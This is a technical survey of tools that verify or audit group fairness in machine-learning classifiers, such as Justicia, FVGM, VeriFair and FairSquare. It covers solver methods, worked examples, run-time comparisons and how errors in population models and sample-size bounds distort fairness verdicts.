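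Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable in high-risk uses. Their argument is strongest for very rare events. If a network failed on one input in a billion, an auditor would need about a billion random inputs to see one failure, whereas a box method can rule out large safe regions at once. Fairness audits seldom involve positive rates that low, but they do involve rare groups. Boxes have an advantage for rare groups defined by an input to the population model, because the verifier can exclude everyone outside the group in a few splits, while sampling has to generate and discard them.

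Random samples can also help a verifier divide the input space into boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use them to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then cut the space into boxes that follow it. A separate check proves whether each box is safe, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but can't make the bounds wrong. The method was up to ten times faster than a basic way of splitting boxes. The tests included the five-input aircraft networks and concerned safety, not fairness. Li and colleagues say that existing methods of this kind suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", where the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

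*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) avoids the staircase problem by using regions with slanted sides. A common type of neuron outputs zero when it is off and a weighted sum of its inputs when it is on. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, so its boundary is flat. The method adds up the exact probability of each region, but N neurons can have up to 2^N on-off patterns. Most exact versions also require a population model built from polynomial pieces, so they can only approximate a bell curve.

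The advantage of this method is that it can check group fairness for both neural networks and random forests. The population model can also be learned from data, for example as a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complicated distribution out of sums and products of simple ones, arranged so that a single pass gives the probability of any box. Morettin and colleagues shortened the running time by splitting the problem into parts and calculating limits in advance, but they say several obstacles remain before the method can handle large systems.

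Some neural-network verifiers advertise fairness checks that don't calculate group rates. *NNV3* (2026) includes a module called FairNNV, which takes one person at a time, changes a sensitive feature such as sex, and tries to prove that the prediction stays the same. On census data, it certified 87% to 89% of the people tested, in under 0.8 seconds each. This avoids the counting problem but can miss differences between groups. The job-offer classifier would score 100% because it doesn't use sex as an input, even though women get offers at 86% of the men's rate. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the tool's documentation, reports that models adjusted to reduce group differences generally scored lower on FairNNV's test than the originals. Group fairness is a planned feature.

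## Finding the most and least favoured groups without listing them all

The statistical parity gap and the disparate impact ratio both depend only on the highest and lowest positive rates among the groups. Ten yes-or-no sensitive features make 1,024 compound groups, but the other 1,022 rates affect neither measure. Equalized odds depends on four rates, the highest and lowest among qualified people and the highest and lowest among unqualified people. A verifier that could find the most and least favoured groups directly could skip all the others.

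To avoid listing every group, a verifier has to use the classifier's rules. Suppose a scoring system gives veterans 5 extra points, and veterans are otherwise like everyone else. Each group of veterans then has at least as high a positive rate as the matching group of non-veterans. A verifier looking for the highest rate can therefore rule out the non-veteran groups, which are half of the total, without calculating any rates. A sampling verifier can't do this because it has access only to the classifier's outputs.

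Ghosh and colleagues built two verifiers that use such reasoning. Justicia works on classifiers written as logical formulas, and FVGM works on linear classifiers, which add up points for each feature and accept anyone whose total reaches a threshold. (One passage of the FVGM paper prints the disparate impact ratio upside down, as the highest rate over the lowest. That ratio is never below 1, so every classifier would pass.)

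### Chance and choice in one formula

An ordinary satisfiability problem asks whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. Stochastic satisfiability, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1985 to model "games against nature", asks how likely the formula is to be true when chance sets some of the variables and a player sets the rest. A solver can work this out one variable at a time, by comparing the probability that the formula is true if the variable is "yes" with the probability if it is "no":

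- If chance sets the variable to "yes" with probability p, take p times the first probability plus 1 − p times the second.
- If the player sets it and wants the formula to be true, take the larger of the two.
- If the player sets it and wants the formula to be false, take the smaller.

The formula describes who gets accepted. To find the most favoured group, the player sets the sensitive features, and chance sets everything else. The choice that makes acceptance most likely is the most favoured group, and the probability of acceptance under that choice is the group's positive rate.

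The player has to choose the group before the other attributes are drawn at random. Suppose a classifier accepts women with a degree and men without one, and half of each sex has a degree. If the player picks a sex before the degree is drawn, the probability of acceptance is 0.5, which is the correct rate for both groups. A player who picks afterwards can always choose the sex that gets accepted, so the probability is 1, which is neither group's rate.

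### One solver call per group, or two in total

Justicia first turns the classifier into a list of conditions that must all hold, called clauses. For a decision tree, it takes each path that ends in rejection and requires the person to leave that path somewhere. The insurance tree from the start of the Justicia paper accepts fit people with an income of at least 0.29 and other people with an income of at least 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let F mean that the person is fit, I that their income is at least 0.29, and J that it is at least 0.69. The formula is then

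(not F, or I) and (F, or J)

In the population as a whole, F has probability 0.41, I has 0.93 and J has 0.09. A person drawn with these probabilities is accepted with probability

0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 ≈ 0.43

Justicia's listing version does a calculation like this for every compound group. It fixes the sensitive features at the group's values and calls a solver to get the rate. At the end it keeps the largest and smallest rates. With ten yes-or-no sensitive features, it calls the solver 1,024 times.

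The search version calls the solver twice, however many groups there are. One call lets the player choose the sensitive features to make acceptance as likely as possible. The other lets the player make rejection as likely as possible, which gives the lowest positive rate because

lowest chance of acceptance = 1 − highest chance of rejection

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this by adding sex to the insurance example and dropping the lower income requirement for fit men. The first clause becomes "not F, or I, or male". The solver finds that men have the highest rate, 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.09 ≈ 0.46. The other call finds that women have the highest chance of rejection, 0.57, so their positive rate is 0.43. The ratio is about 0.94. The paper names the most favoured group as men under 40 and the least favoured as women under 40, but age doesn't appear in the formula, so older men have the same rate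 as younger men and the solver's choice between them is arbitrary.

This example also shows how a solver can avoid checking every group. Being male satisfies the first clause, so men only have to satisfy "F, or J", while women have to satisfy that clause and another one. Extra conditions can never make acceptance more likely, so once the solver has computed the men's rate, it can rule out a higher rate for any group of women. For this kind of search, Justicia uses a solver by Lee, Wang and Jiang that learns from such comparisons between sets of clauses.

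Two calls aren't always less work than 1,024, though. Each call in the listing version calculates the rate of one known group, which is already #P-hard, while each call in the search version also has to find the group. Ghosh and colleagues note that this kind of problem is NP^PP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve quickly if it could guess the right answer (here, a group) and then check the guess with instant answers to PP questions. PP is a class of yes-or-no questions such as whether more than half of all combinations satisfy a formula. In the worst case, a solver may have to go through nearly all the groups inside a single call.

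In tests on the Adult census data, the search version was faster than the listing version, and its lead grew as Ghosh and colleagues raised the number of groups to 40. They describe the improvement as exponential, but the listing version makes one call per group, so its running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of groups, and exponentially only in the number of features. Even the slowest runs took a few seconds. Because the tests stopped at 40 groups, they don't show how fast either version would be with thousands.

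### FVGM's shortcut for linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are awkward for Justicia because turning a sum of points into clauses usually adds many extra variables. Ghosh and colleagues suggest shortening the formula by dropping features with small weights. That can change the classifier, and if a sensitive feature has a small weight, dropping it can remove the effect the auditor is looking for.

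FVGM works with the sum directly. It requires yes-or-no features and whole-number weights, and it assumes at first that the features are independent. Let prob(i, t) be the probability that the features from number i onwards contribute at least t points. If feature i isn't sensitive, has weight w and is "yes" with probability p, then

prob(i, t) = p × prob(i + 1, t − w) + (1 − p) × prob(i + 1, t)

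A sensitive feature needs no probability. To find the highest rate, FVGM sets it to "yes" if its weight is positive and "no" otherwise:

prob(i, t) = prob(i + 1, t − max(w, 0))

To find the lowest rate, it uses min in place of max. When no features are left, the probability is 1 if t is zero or less, and 0 if t is positive.

In the example that Ghosh and colleagues give in the FVGM paper, a classifier accepts people for whom

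P + Q + R − S ≥ 2

P is the only sensitive feature. Q, R and S are "yes" with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. For the highest rate, FVGM sets P to "yes", which leaves one more point to find. It can then build up the answer from the last feature:

| Features left | Points needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0.7 |
| S | 1 | 0 |
| R, S | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 |
| R, S | 1 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35 |
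| Q, R, S | 1 | 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55 |

The highest positive rate is 0.55. To find the lowest rate, FVGM sets P to "no", so both points have to come from Q, R and S. That happens only if Q and R are "yes" and S is "no", which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap is 0.41 and the ratio is about 0.25.

FVGM calculates the 0.7 in the second row once, stores it, and uses it both for people with Q but not R and for people with R but not Q. This technique, called dynamic programming, avoids going through every combination. The number of stored entries is at most the number of non-sensitive features times the number of different point totals. The same method took about 9,000 steps for the scoring system with 30 features worth up to 10 points each. Adding ten yes-or-no sensitive features to that system would create 1,024 groups but add only about ten steps to each of the two runs.

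This running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it grows with the size of the weights as well as their number. Each extra decimal digit of precision makes the weights ten times larger and can make the computation take ten times as long. FVGM therefore multiplies the original weights by a number from 1 to 100 and rounds them. It also sorts continuous features into at most ten bins. Ghosh and colleagues choose the multiplier and the number of bins by comparing the rounded classifier with the original on held-out data.

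Rounding can erase a small effect. In the FVGM paper's version of the insurance example, the classifier accepts people for whom

9.37 × income + 9.75 × fitness − 0.34 × (aged 40 or over) ≥ 9.4

With a multiplier of 1, the weight on age rounds to zero. With a multiplier of 100, it becomes −34 and survives.

The method as published covers only yes-or-no sensitive features. If a verifier stored three racial categories as three yes-or-no features with weights of 3, 2 and −1, the rule for finding the highest rate would set the first two to "yes" and give a score of 5 to a group that has no members. Picking only the category with the largest weight fixes this and takes almost no computation.

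### What the run times compare

Ghosh and colleagues timed Justicia against FairSquare and VeriFair on four datasets, with a limit of 900 seconds. Ricci concerns promotion exams for firefighters, Titanic concerns the ship's passengers, and COMPAS concerns reoffending. Logistic regression is a kind of linear classifier. The times are in seconds:

| Dataset | Classifier | Justicia | VeriFair | FairSquare |
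|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | decision tree | 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Titanic | decision tree | 0.1 | 1.2 | 16.0 |
| COMPAS | decision tree | 0.1 | 15.9 | 36.9 |
| Adult | decision tree | 0.2 | 295.6 | timed out |
| Ricci | logistic regression | 0.2 | 2.2 | timed out |
| Titanic | logistic regression | 0.9 | 0.8 | timed out |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 0.2 | 11.3 | timed out |
| Adult | logistic regression | 1.0 | 61.1 | timed out |

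The paper describes its method as one to three orders of magnitude faster than VeriFair, although VeriFair was slightly faster on one of the eight problems. VeriFair and FairSquare had only one sensitive feature to check, so the results in the table don't test the search for the most and least favoured groups.

Part of Justicia's lead probably comes from the programming language. Justicia is written in Python, but a separate compiled solver does the heavy calculation (ssatABC in the code that Ghosh, Basu and Meel published). VeriFair's running time goes into running the classifier and the population model repeatedly, so the C++ rewriting that made two of its earlier test problems run over 300 times faster could cut its time on the Adult decision tree from 295.6 seconds to about one.

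VeriFair's running time also depends on the threshold and the error probability Δ, and the Justicia paper reports neither. The paper's other results suggest why the Adult tree took so long. For a decision tree on Adult with race as the sensitive feature, it reports a ratio of 0.82 and a gap of 0.02, which imply positive rates of only about 0.11 and 0.09. If the timed tree was similar and VeriFair used its usual threshold of 0.85 with Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it would have needed several million draws per group, which takes minutes in Python. Justicia calculates the rates themselves, so its running time doesn't depend on how close the ratio is to a threshold.

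The FVGM paper's comparison, in which FVGM was the only tool to solve all 100 problems, has some of the same gaps. Like VeriFair, FVGM is written in Python, so compiling both tools might not change the comparison between them much. But the tools weren't all solving the same problem. FVGM checked a classifier with binned inputs and rounded weights, and its population model included relationships between features, which the other tools ignored.

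FVGM's advantage over Justicia is easier to interpret, because both tools calculate exact rates for discretised features. Ghosh and colleagues attribute Justicia's 20 or so timeouts to translating linear classifiers into clauses, a step FVGM avoids.

### Using exact rates to compare classifiers

A fast exact calculation helps an auditor compare many versions of a classifier, because random noise can't obscure small differences between them. Ghosh and colleagues used Justicia to check a method that reweights training records to reduce bias. On Adult, with race as the sensitive feature, the method raised the disparate impact ratio of a logistic regression from 0.23 to 0.85. It lowered the ratio of a decision tree from 0.82 to 0.60, which an auditor who checked only the logistic regression would have missed.

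They also used FVGM to look for the causes of unfairness. For each feature, FVGM replaces the feature's real distribution with a uniform one and recalculates a group's positive rate. On COMPAS, the classifier predicted reoffending for 46% of women and 61% of men, and changing the distribution of age moved the men's rate more than the women's. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the classifier's predictions for men depend heavily on age. The method is weaker for rare features, because a uniform distribution gives half of all people a feature that perhaps one in fifty really has. A large change may then reflect the artificial population more than the classifier.

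An auditor also has to check what "most favoured" means. In COMPAS, the positive prediction is that someone will reoffend, so the "most favoured" group under the formula is the one the classifier disadvantages most.

Some fairness measures require knowing which group is most favoured, not just its rate. Path-specific causal fairness, in the version FVGM checks, measures how much the groups' rates would still differ if certain features, such as education, had the same distribution in every group as in the most favoured one. VeriFair can check a related measure if the user names the majority group in advance. Bastani and colleagues did this for three of the FairSquare problems, with years of education as the feature, and VeriFair judged all three fair in under nine seconds each.

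### When features depend on the group

Justicia's search version uses one set of probabilities for everybody. On the original insurance tree, it would therefore find a positive rate of 0.43 for both age groups, because the tree doesn't use age. The true rates are far apart because younger people are much fitter. With separate probabilities for each age group, the same formula gives

under 40: 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.72

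40 or over: 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.18 ≈ 0.19

The paper gives the second rate as 0.18. The search version would return a ratio of 1 for a classifier whose real ratio is about a quarter.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the search and listing versions give the same answer, but the proof holds only if both use the same probabilities. The published listing algorithm calculates new probabilities for each group. On the insurance tree, the two published algorithms would give different answers.

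Ghosh and colleagues timed a third version of Justicia, which uses group-specific probabilities. Its running time grew in much the same way as that of the version that lists every group. So Justicia can account for differences between groups in features such as income, or it can avoid listing the groups, but none of the three versions does both.

FVGM's shortcut has the same limit. Suppose a classifier gives 1 point for a sensitive feature P and 2 points for Q, and accepts anyone with at least 2 points. P has a positive weight, so FVGM's rule would choose people with P as the most favoured group. But the classifier accepts exactly the people who have Q. If 20% of people with P have Q, and 70% of people without P do, people with P are the least favoured group.

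To handle such cases, FVGM uses a Bayesian network, which records which features influence which others and how strongly. In the paper's example, suppose now that Q has probability 0.6 among people with P and 0.3 among people without. The other two features don't change, so the earlier table still supplies the values for R and S:

with P: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65

without P: 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0 ≈ 0.11

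FVGM can no longer use the sign of P's weight, so it calculates the rate with and without P and keeps the larger. The paper's diagram of the search for the highest rate shows both branches. FVGM is enumerating groups again, though here there are only two. If ten sensitive features influence other features, there are 1,024 branches.

FVGM can take even longer than that, because it also branches on the non-sensitive features in the network. Its running time includes a term of 2^|V|, where |V| is the number of features in the network, sensitive or not. With ten sensitive features that influence 20 others, that is about a billion combinations. If those 20 features are independent within each group, it is faster to list the groups and run FVGM's simpler method on each one. With weights of up to 10 points, this takes about 4,000 steps per group, or 4 million in total.

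FVGM still finished all 100 problems within the time limit. A network of 40 features would have had about a trillion combinations, far too many for a Python program to go through in 900 seconds. The networks must have been fairly small, or FVGM must have stopped early on most branches, as it does once the remaining features can't change the outcome.

FVGM doesn't have to list every group if only a few sensitive features influence the others. If three out of ten do, it has to branch on those three, which gives eight cases, and can choose the values of the other seven from the signs of their weights. But an auditor needs good evidence that those seven have no influence, since leaving out a real influence makes the rates wrong.

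Justicia's search version could also keep its two calls if its formula gave each age group its own chance variables. One variable would represent whether a younger person is fit, with probability 0.82, and another whether an older person is fit, with probability 0.01. The formula would use whichever matched the age that the player chose. The solver would then find the correct rates for the insurance tree, but it would need more computation. The clauses for the two age groups would contain different variables, so the solver could no longer rule out one group by comparing its clauses with the other's. Ghosh and colleagues leave solvers that directly handle conditional probabilities to future work.

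No solver can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly the people who have a certain qualification, and the share of people who have it differs from group to group with no pattern. With ten yes-or-no sensitive features, the population model then contains 1,024 separate shares. Any of them could be the highest, so an exact verifier has to read them all.

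## When the population model is wrong

A fairness verdict applies to the people that the population model describes. If the real population is different, the verdict can be wrong even though the verifier made no mistake. The error in an estimated rate therefore has two parts:

estimated rate − real rate = (estimated rate − model's rate) + (model's rate − real rate)

Drawing more simulated people reduces the first part, sampling error, but doesn't change the second, model error.

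When the population model is wrong, more draws make the auditor more certain of the wrong ratio. Suppose an auditor uses the job-offer model, in which women average 10 years of experience, but real female applicants average 8. The model's ratio is 0.864, but the real ratio is about 0.75, which breaches the 80% rule. With Δ = 0.05, VeriFair's range of possible ratios after 1,000 draws per group would be about 0.70 to 1.03, which happens to include the real ratio. After about 6,170 draws, it would return "fair". After a million, the range would be 0.859 to 0.869, which excludes the real ratio.

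Model error can come from having too few records or from a wrong assumption, such as treating two related features as independent. More records reduce only the first kind of error.

### The insurance tree without the effect of age

The health-insurance tree, which requires an income of at least 0.29 from fit people and at least 0.69 from everyone else, shows how much damage one wrong assumption can do. Ghosh and colleagues give these probabilities for the three conditions, and the last row follows from them:

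| | Everyone | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Income at least 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Income at least 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Accepted | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

A model that uses the first column for both age groups gives a disparate impact ratio of 1. With separate columns, the ratio is 0.26.

Each feature probability in the first column is roughly the average of the other two columns, so the first column describes the population correctly one feature at a time. If the age groups are equally large, the overall acceptance rate is also nearly right, at 0.43 instead of about 0.46. An auditor who checked the model against these overall figures would find almost nothing wrong with it.

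A false assumption doesn't always change the result. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the two income conditions aren't independent, since income of at least 0.69 implies income of at least 0.29. But the tree applies only one of them to any given person, so treating them as independent doesn't change the acceptance rate.

### Where the 0.99 came from

Ghosh and colleagues used this tree to compare the accuracy of four tools, because its fairness measures can be worked out exactly:

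| | Exact | Justicia | AIF360 | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | none | none |

They conclude that Justicia is much more accurate than FairSquare and VeriFair, with an error below 1%. (That must mean one percentage point, since 0.25 is about 4% below 0.26.)

A more likely explanation for the 0.99 is that FairSquare and VeriFair were given a population model in which fitness and income didn't depend on age. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe that model. Under such a model the true ratio is exactly 1. At its usual threshold of 0.85 and Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair would stop after about 19,000 draws per group, when the estimated ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so an estimate of 0.99 would be unremarkable. If the model had included the effect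 of age, an estimate that far from 0.26 would be practically impossible.

FairSquare and VeriFair also agree, although FairSquare adds up the probabilities of boxes and VeriFair counts random people. A flaw in one method wouldn't explain the same error in the other, but a flaw in an input they share would. AIF360, which measures rates in the records it is given, got 0.25, so the difference between the age groups was present in the data. In their later paper on FVGM, Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor results of FairSquare, VeriFair and Justicia in a similar test to "ignoring correlations among the features". A mistake in setting up the tools or reading their output could also have produced the 0.99, but it would have to affect both tools.

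Both tools can account for such relationships. VeriFair accepts any population model that it can sample, and in the job-offer model, men and women have different amounts of experience. Bastani and colleagues used 39 benchmark problems, which pair each of 13 classifiers with three population models. VeriFair's verdict was "fair" for all 13 classifiers when the features were independent, but "unfair" for the same seven under each of the two models with related features. FairSquare gave the same verdict on every problem it finished.

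Changing the population model reversed more than half of the verdicts, while repeating VeriFair's runs with new random draws reversed none. At Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, each verdict is almost certainly right for its own model. But for those seven classifiers, a "fair" and an "unfair" verdict can't both be right about the same real population. The 0.99 in the insurance test is a reason for auditors to be careful about what they put into a verifier, but it is poor evidence that sampling is inaccurate.

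### Bayesian networks as population models

A Bayesian network is one way to include relationships between features. It's a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features that depend on it directly, and a table of probabilities for each feature given its "parents", the features whose arrows point to it. The probability of any complete description of a person is a product with one factor per feature:

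Pr(person) = Pr(feature 1 | its parents) × Pr(feature 2 | its parents) × …

For the insurance tree, arrows from age to fitness and from age to income are enough to recover the two columns of the table. For other classifiers, the model also needs arrows between the non-sensitive features. Suppose an employer hires people who have both a degree and a licence, and half of each sex has a degree and half has a licence. Among people with a degree, 80% of men and 20% of women also have a licence, so the employer hires 40% of all men and 10% of all women. A model with separate probabilities for each sex, but no link between degree and licence, gives a hiring rate of 25% for both.

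FVGM learns its network from records. Ghosh and colleagues use a hill-climbing search, which makes one change to the diagram at a time to improve a score of how well it fits the records. The search can get stuck on a diagram that no single change improves. They then fill in each table with the shares found in the records. They don't allow arrows into sensitive features, but this doesn't limit which group rates the network can represent, because computing those rates only requires the distribution of the other features within each group.

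To test accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues generated artificial populations with one yes-or-no sensitive feature and between one and four others. Each of the others followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a different, randomly chosen mean for each group. They made 100 populations of each size, trained linear classifiers on them and calculated the exact ratios. For one kind of classifier, with five features in total, the results averaged over the 100 populations were:

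| | Average disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.089 |
| FVGM | 0.094 |
| Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair | at least 0.233 |

FVGM was much closer. (Its errors on individual populations may have been larger, since errors can cancel out in an average.) If the individual ratios were all near these averages, the error would seldom have mattered under the 80% rule, because 0.233 and 0.089 both clearly breach it. But in the insurance test, the error reversed the verdict.

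The test doesn't show that FVGM's algorithm is more accurate than sampling, though. Within each group, the non-sensitive features were independent, as the formula for the exact ratio assumes. The populations therefore had the same structure as the job-offer model, with normal distributions whose means depend on the group. An auditor could have described them in a short program and given it to VeriFair, whose estimate would have converged to the exact ratio. The experiment also left out cases like the degree and the licence, where a network can improve most on separate probabilities for each group.

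FVGM needs the network partly because of how it prepares the data. It splits each continuous feature into bins and turns each bin into a separate yes-or-no feature, so exactly one of a feature's bins should be "yes" for any person. If a model treated ten equally likely bins as independent, about 35% of its simulated people would fall in no bin and 26% would fall in more than one. VeriFair can use the continuous values directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

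A network with more arrows requires fewer assumptions, but it has more probabilities to estimate. A feature with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Even 20,000 records, spread evenly, provide only about 20 records per probability.

### Why a small Δ doesn't help with few records

A rate estimated from 20 people has a standard error of about 0.11 if the true rate is one half. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly the people who hold a certain certificate, and half of the men and half of the women hold it, so the true ratio of their acceptance rates is 1. An auditor has records of 20 men and 20 women and uses the share of each group with the certificate as the population model. In about 46% of such audits, the model's ratio will be below 0.8, and VeriFair with Δ = 10⁻¹⁰ will almost certainly report that the classifier is unfair. A FairSquare proof based on the same model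 would have the same fault.

Very small samples can also produce rates of exactly zero. If 10% of a group holds the certificate, a sample of 20 people will contain no holders about 12% of the time, and the fitted model will then give the group an acceptance rate of zero. In an appendix to the preprint of the Justicia paper, Ghosh, Basu and Meel report a ratio of 0.00 and a gap of 0.03 for one classifier trained on German credit data, with age as the sensitive feature. The most favoured group's rate must therefore be about 0.03, and the least favoured group's rate must be close to zero. They fitted the feature distribution to a fifth of the dataset at a time, so there may have been too few records to distinguish a small rate from zero.

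If an auditor knows roughly how far off the model's rates could be, they can add that amount to the error bound for each rate. In the job-offer example, VeriFair can confirm the 80% rule only if the total error in each rate is at most 0.0325. If the model's rates could be off by 0.05, the auditor can't reach a sound verdict however many people the verifier simulates. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the rates to within 0.0325 from real applicants takes about 2,070 people of each sex. A population model can reduce this number only if its assumptions add correct information that the records don't contain.

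Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting population models with standard statistical tools, including Bayesian networks and generative neural networks. They used two generative neural networks in their dog-sketch experiment, so the ratio of 0.59 describes sketches drawn by the networks. The ratio for sketches drawn by people could be different if one network imitates its group better than the other does.

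They also point out that VeriFair can work without a population model by sampling real people as they arrive. This removes model error if those people are representative of the population that matters. But an unfair classifier would stay in use until VeriFair detected it, and its decisions would affect every person sampled.

### Justicia's bound for limited records

Ghosh and colleagues do try to account for limited records. They prove a theorem about the number of records, k, that Justicia needs to estimate its feature probabilities. Let n be the number of sensitive features, m the number of other features, p the true positive rate that Justicia is looking for and p̂ its estimate. The theorem says that with

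k = O( (n + ln(1/δ)) × ln m / ln ε₀ )

records, p̂ is at most ε₀ × p with probability 1 − δ. The O means "up to a constant factor", and ε₀ is a number of at least 1, such as 1.1 for an overestimate of at most 10%. A corollary then applies this to the fairness measures:

estimated ratio ≤ ε₀ × true ratio

estimated gap ≤ 2ε₀ × true gap

The second line can't be right. If two groups have equal true rates, the true gap is zero, so the bound would require the estimated gap to be exactly zero. Suppose a classifier accepts women with a degree and men with a licence, and half of all people have each qualification, independently of sex and of each other. Justicia would estimate the share of people with each qualification from the records. With 100 records, the two estimates are exactly equal only 5.6% of the time, so the bound fails the other 94% of the time, whatever the value of ε₀. With 10,000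 records it fails more than 99% of the time, because an exact tie becomes less likely as the number of records grows.

The proof in the preprint by Ghosh and colleagues shows where the mistake is. It takes upper limits on the estimates of the highest and lowest rates and subtracts one from the other. But an upper limit on the estimate of the lowest rate doesn't stop that estimate from being far too low. If both true rates are 0.5 and ε₀ is 1.1, estimates of 0.55 and 0.30 satisfy both limits and give a gap of 0.25. The published corollary has 2ε₀ where the preprint has ε₀, but this makes no difference when the true gap is zero, as it is here. The bound on the ratio has the same flaw. The proof also divides the highest rate by the lowest, the reverse of the paper's definition, but either version needs a lower limit on one of the estimates.

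The theorem itself has a problem when features are rare, because its formula for k doesn't depend on p. Suppose a classifier accepts only people with a feature that a fraction 1/(5k) of the population has. A sample of k records will include at least one of them about 18% of the time, and the estimate will then be at least five times too high. The theorem therefore fails for ε₀ = 2 and δ = 0.01, unless the hidden constant depends on how rare the feature is.

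A version with limits on both sides would work. If every estimated rate lies between p/ε₀ and ε₀ × p, the estimated ratio is within a factor of ε₀² of the true one, and

error in the gap ≤ (ε₀ − 1) × (highest rate + lowest rate)

With ε₀ = 1.1 and two true rates of 0.5, this allows an estimated gap of up to 0.1, even though the true gap is zero. Two-sided limits would require more records when the rates are small.

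Even a corrected theorem would cover only the error from limited records. Its "true" rate p is calculated from each feature's true probability, assuming the features are independent. For the insurance tree with one set of probabilities for everybody, that rate is 0.43. More records would bring Justicia's estimate closer to 0.43, not to the real rates of 0.72 and 0.19.

### Stable estimates and accurate estimates

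Ghosh and colleagues also compared how much Justicia's and AIF360's results vary from sample to sample. Across a range of sample sizes, the standard deviation of Justicia's ratios and gaps was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of AIF360's. They therefore call Justicia more robust, and explain that AIF360 measures fairness on a fixed test dataset while Justicia estimates it for the underlying distribution.

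But Justicia also estimates that distribution from records. An auditor who collects more data to reduce a standard deviation needs 100 times as many records to make it 10 times smaller, and 10,000 times as many to make it 100 times smaller. Justicia had no extra data, so its stability must come largely from its assumptions.

Correct assumptions can reduce the noise somewhat. Suppose a classifier accepts people who meet several independent requirements, and 10% of people meet them all. Estimating the share who meet each requirement and multiplying those shares reduces the standard deviation by at most about half, compared with counting the people who meet every requirement. A reduction of 10 to 100 times suggests another cause. Perhaps Justicia used the same feature probabilities for every group, so the same noise affected every rate and largely cancelled out when the rates were compared.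 The paper doesn't specify which version of Justicia produced these results.

Lower variance means lower error only if the estimates centre on the right value:

average squared error = variance + (average estimate − true value)²

The insurance tree is an extreme case. With records of 100 people in each age group, AIF360's ratio would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 around a true value of 0.26. The version of Justicia that uses one set of probabilities for everybody would always return a ratio of 1, so its standard deviation would be zero and its error would be 0.74. In the accuracy test on this tree, where the right answer was known, Justicia and AIF360 reported identical figures.

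AIF360's noisier measurements are useful for checking a population model. An auditor can compare each group's rate under the model with the rate among real people whose records were not used to fit it. If the insurance tree accepts 43% of each age group under the model, it should accept about 43 of 100 real people from each group, give or take 5. The actual numbers would be around 72 and 19, so 200 records would be enough to expose the error. With only 20 people in a group, the check would often miss an error of 0.2 in that group's rate.

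## Choosing which cases to query

A regulator who audits a company's classifier from outside has to send each case to the company to get a decision. The company may charge for queries, limit their number or object to revealing so much about its product. Descriptions of people are often easier to get than the company's decisions, so the auditor mainly needs to keep the number of queries low.

Plain sampling uses a lot of them. To measure the gap between the highest and lowest of k rates to within ε, it is enough to measure each rate to within ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give

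total queries = 2k × ln(2k/Δ) / ε²

With two groups and Δ = 0.05, estimating the gap to within 0.05 takes about 7,000 queries, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 175,000. With four groups, estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 406,000.

### Skipping answers that are already implied

An auditor can use far fewer queries if she knows what kind of classifier the company uses. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. If the lender accepts a score of 500, it also accepts every higher score, so the auditor can skip those. She finds the cut-off in at most ten queries by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. She can then calculate every group's acceptance rate from the population model without further queries.

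*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) applies this idea to any family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given list of features. It assumes that the auditor knows the population and that the company's classifier belongs to the family. After each answer, the auditor discards every classifier in the family that would have answered differently. She can stop before identifying the company's classifier, once the gaps of the remaining classifiers span at most 2ε. She then reports the midpoint of that range, which is off by at most ε.

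The best next query is the one that leaves the least work after the less helpful answer. If V is the set of remaining classifiers, the number of further queries is

cost(V) = 0, if the gaps in V span at most 2ε

cost(V) = 1 + min over cases of [max over answers of cost(V after that answer)], otherwise

No method without randomness can guarantee fewer queries. But calculating this minimum means looking ahead through every sequence of questions and answers, and Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating it closely is intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

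In the paper's practical alternative, the auditor guesses a classifier, then looks for a short list of cases that would determine the gap if the guess were right about all of them. The auditor queries those cases, and the audit ends if the company's answers match the guess. If they don't, the auditor uses the mismatch to make a better guess. In the paper's experiments, this narrowed the range of possible gaps more than sampling did with the same number of queries. The guarantee is weaker, because it bounds the number of queries by the optimal number multiplied by several logarithms. For a family of a million classifiers and a pool of 10,000 people, the product of those logarithms is more than 3,000.

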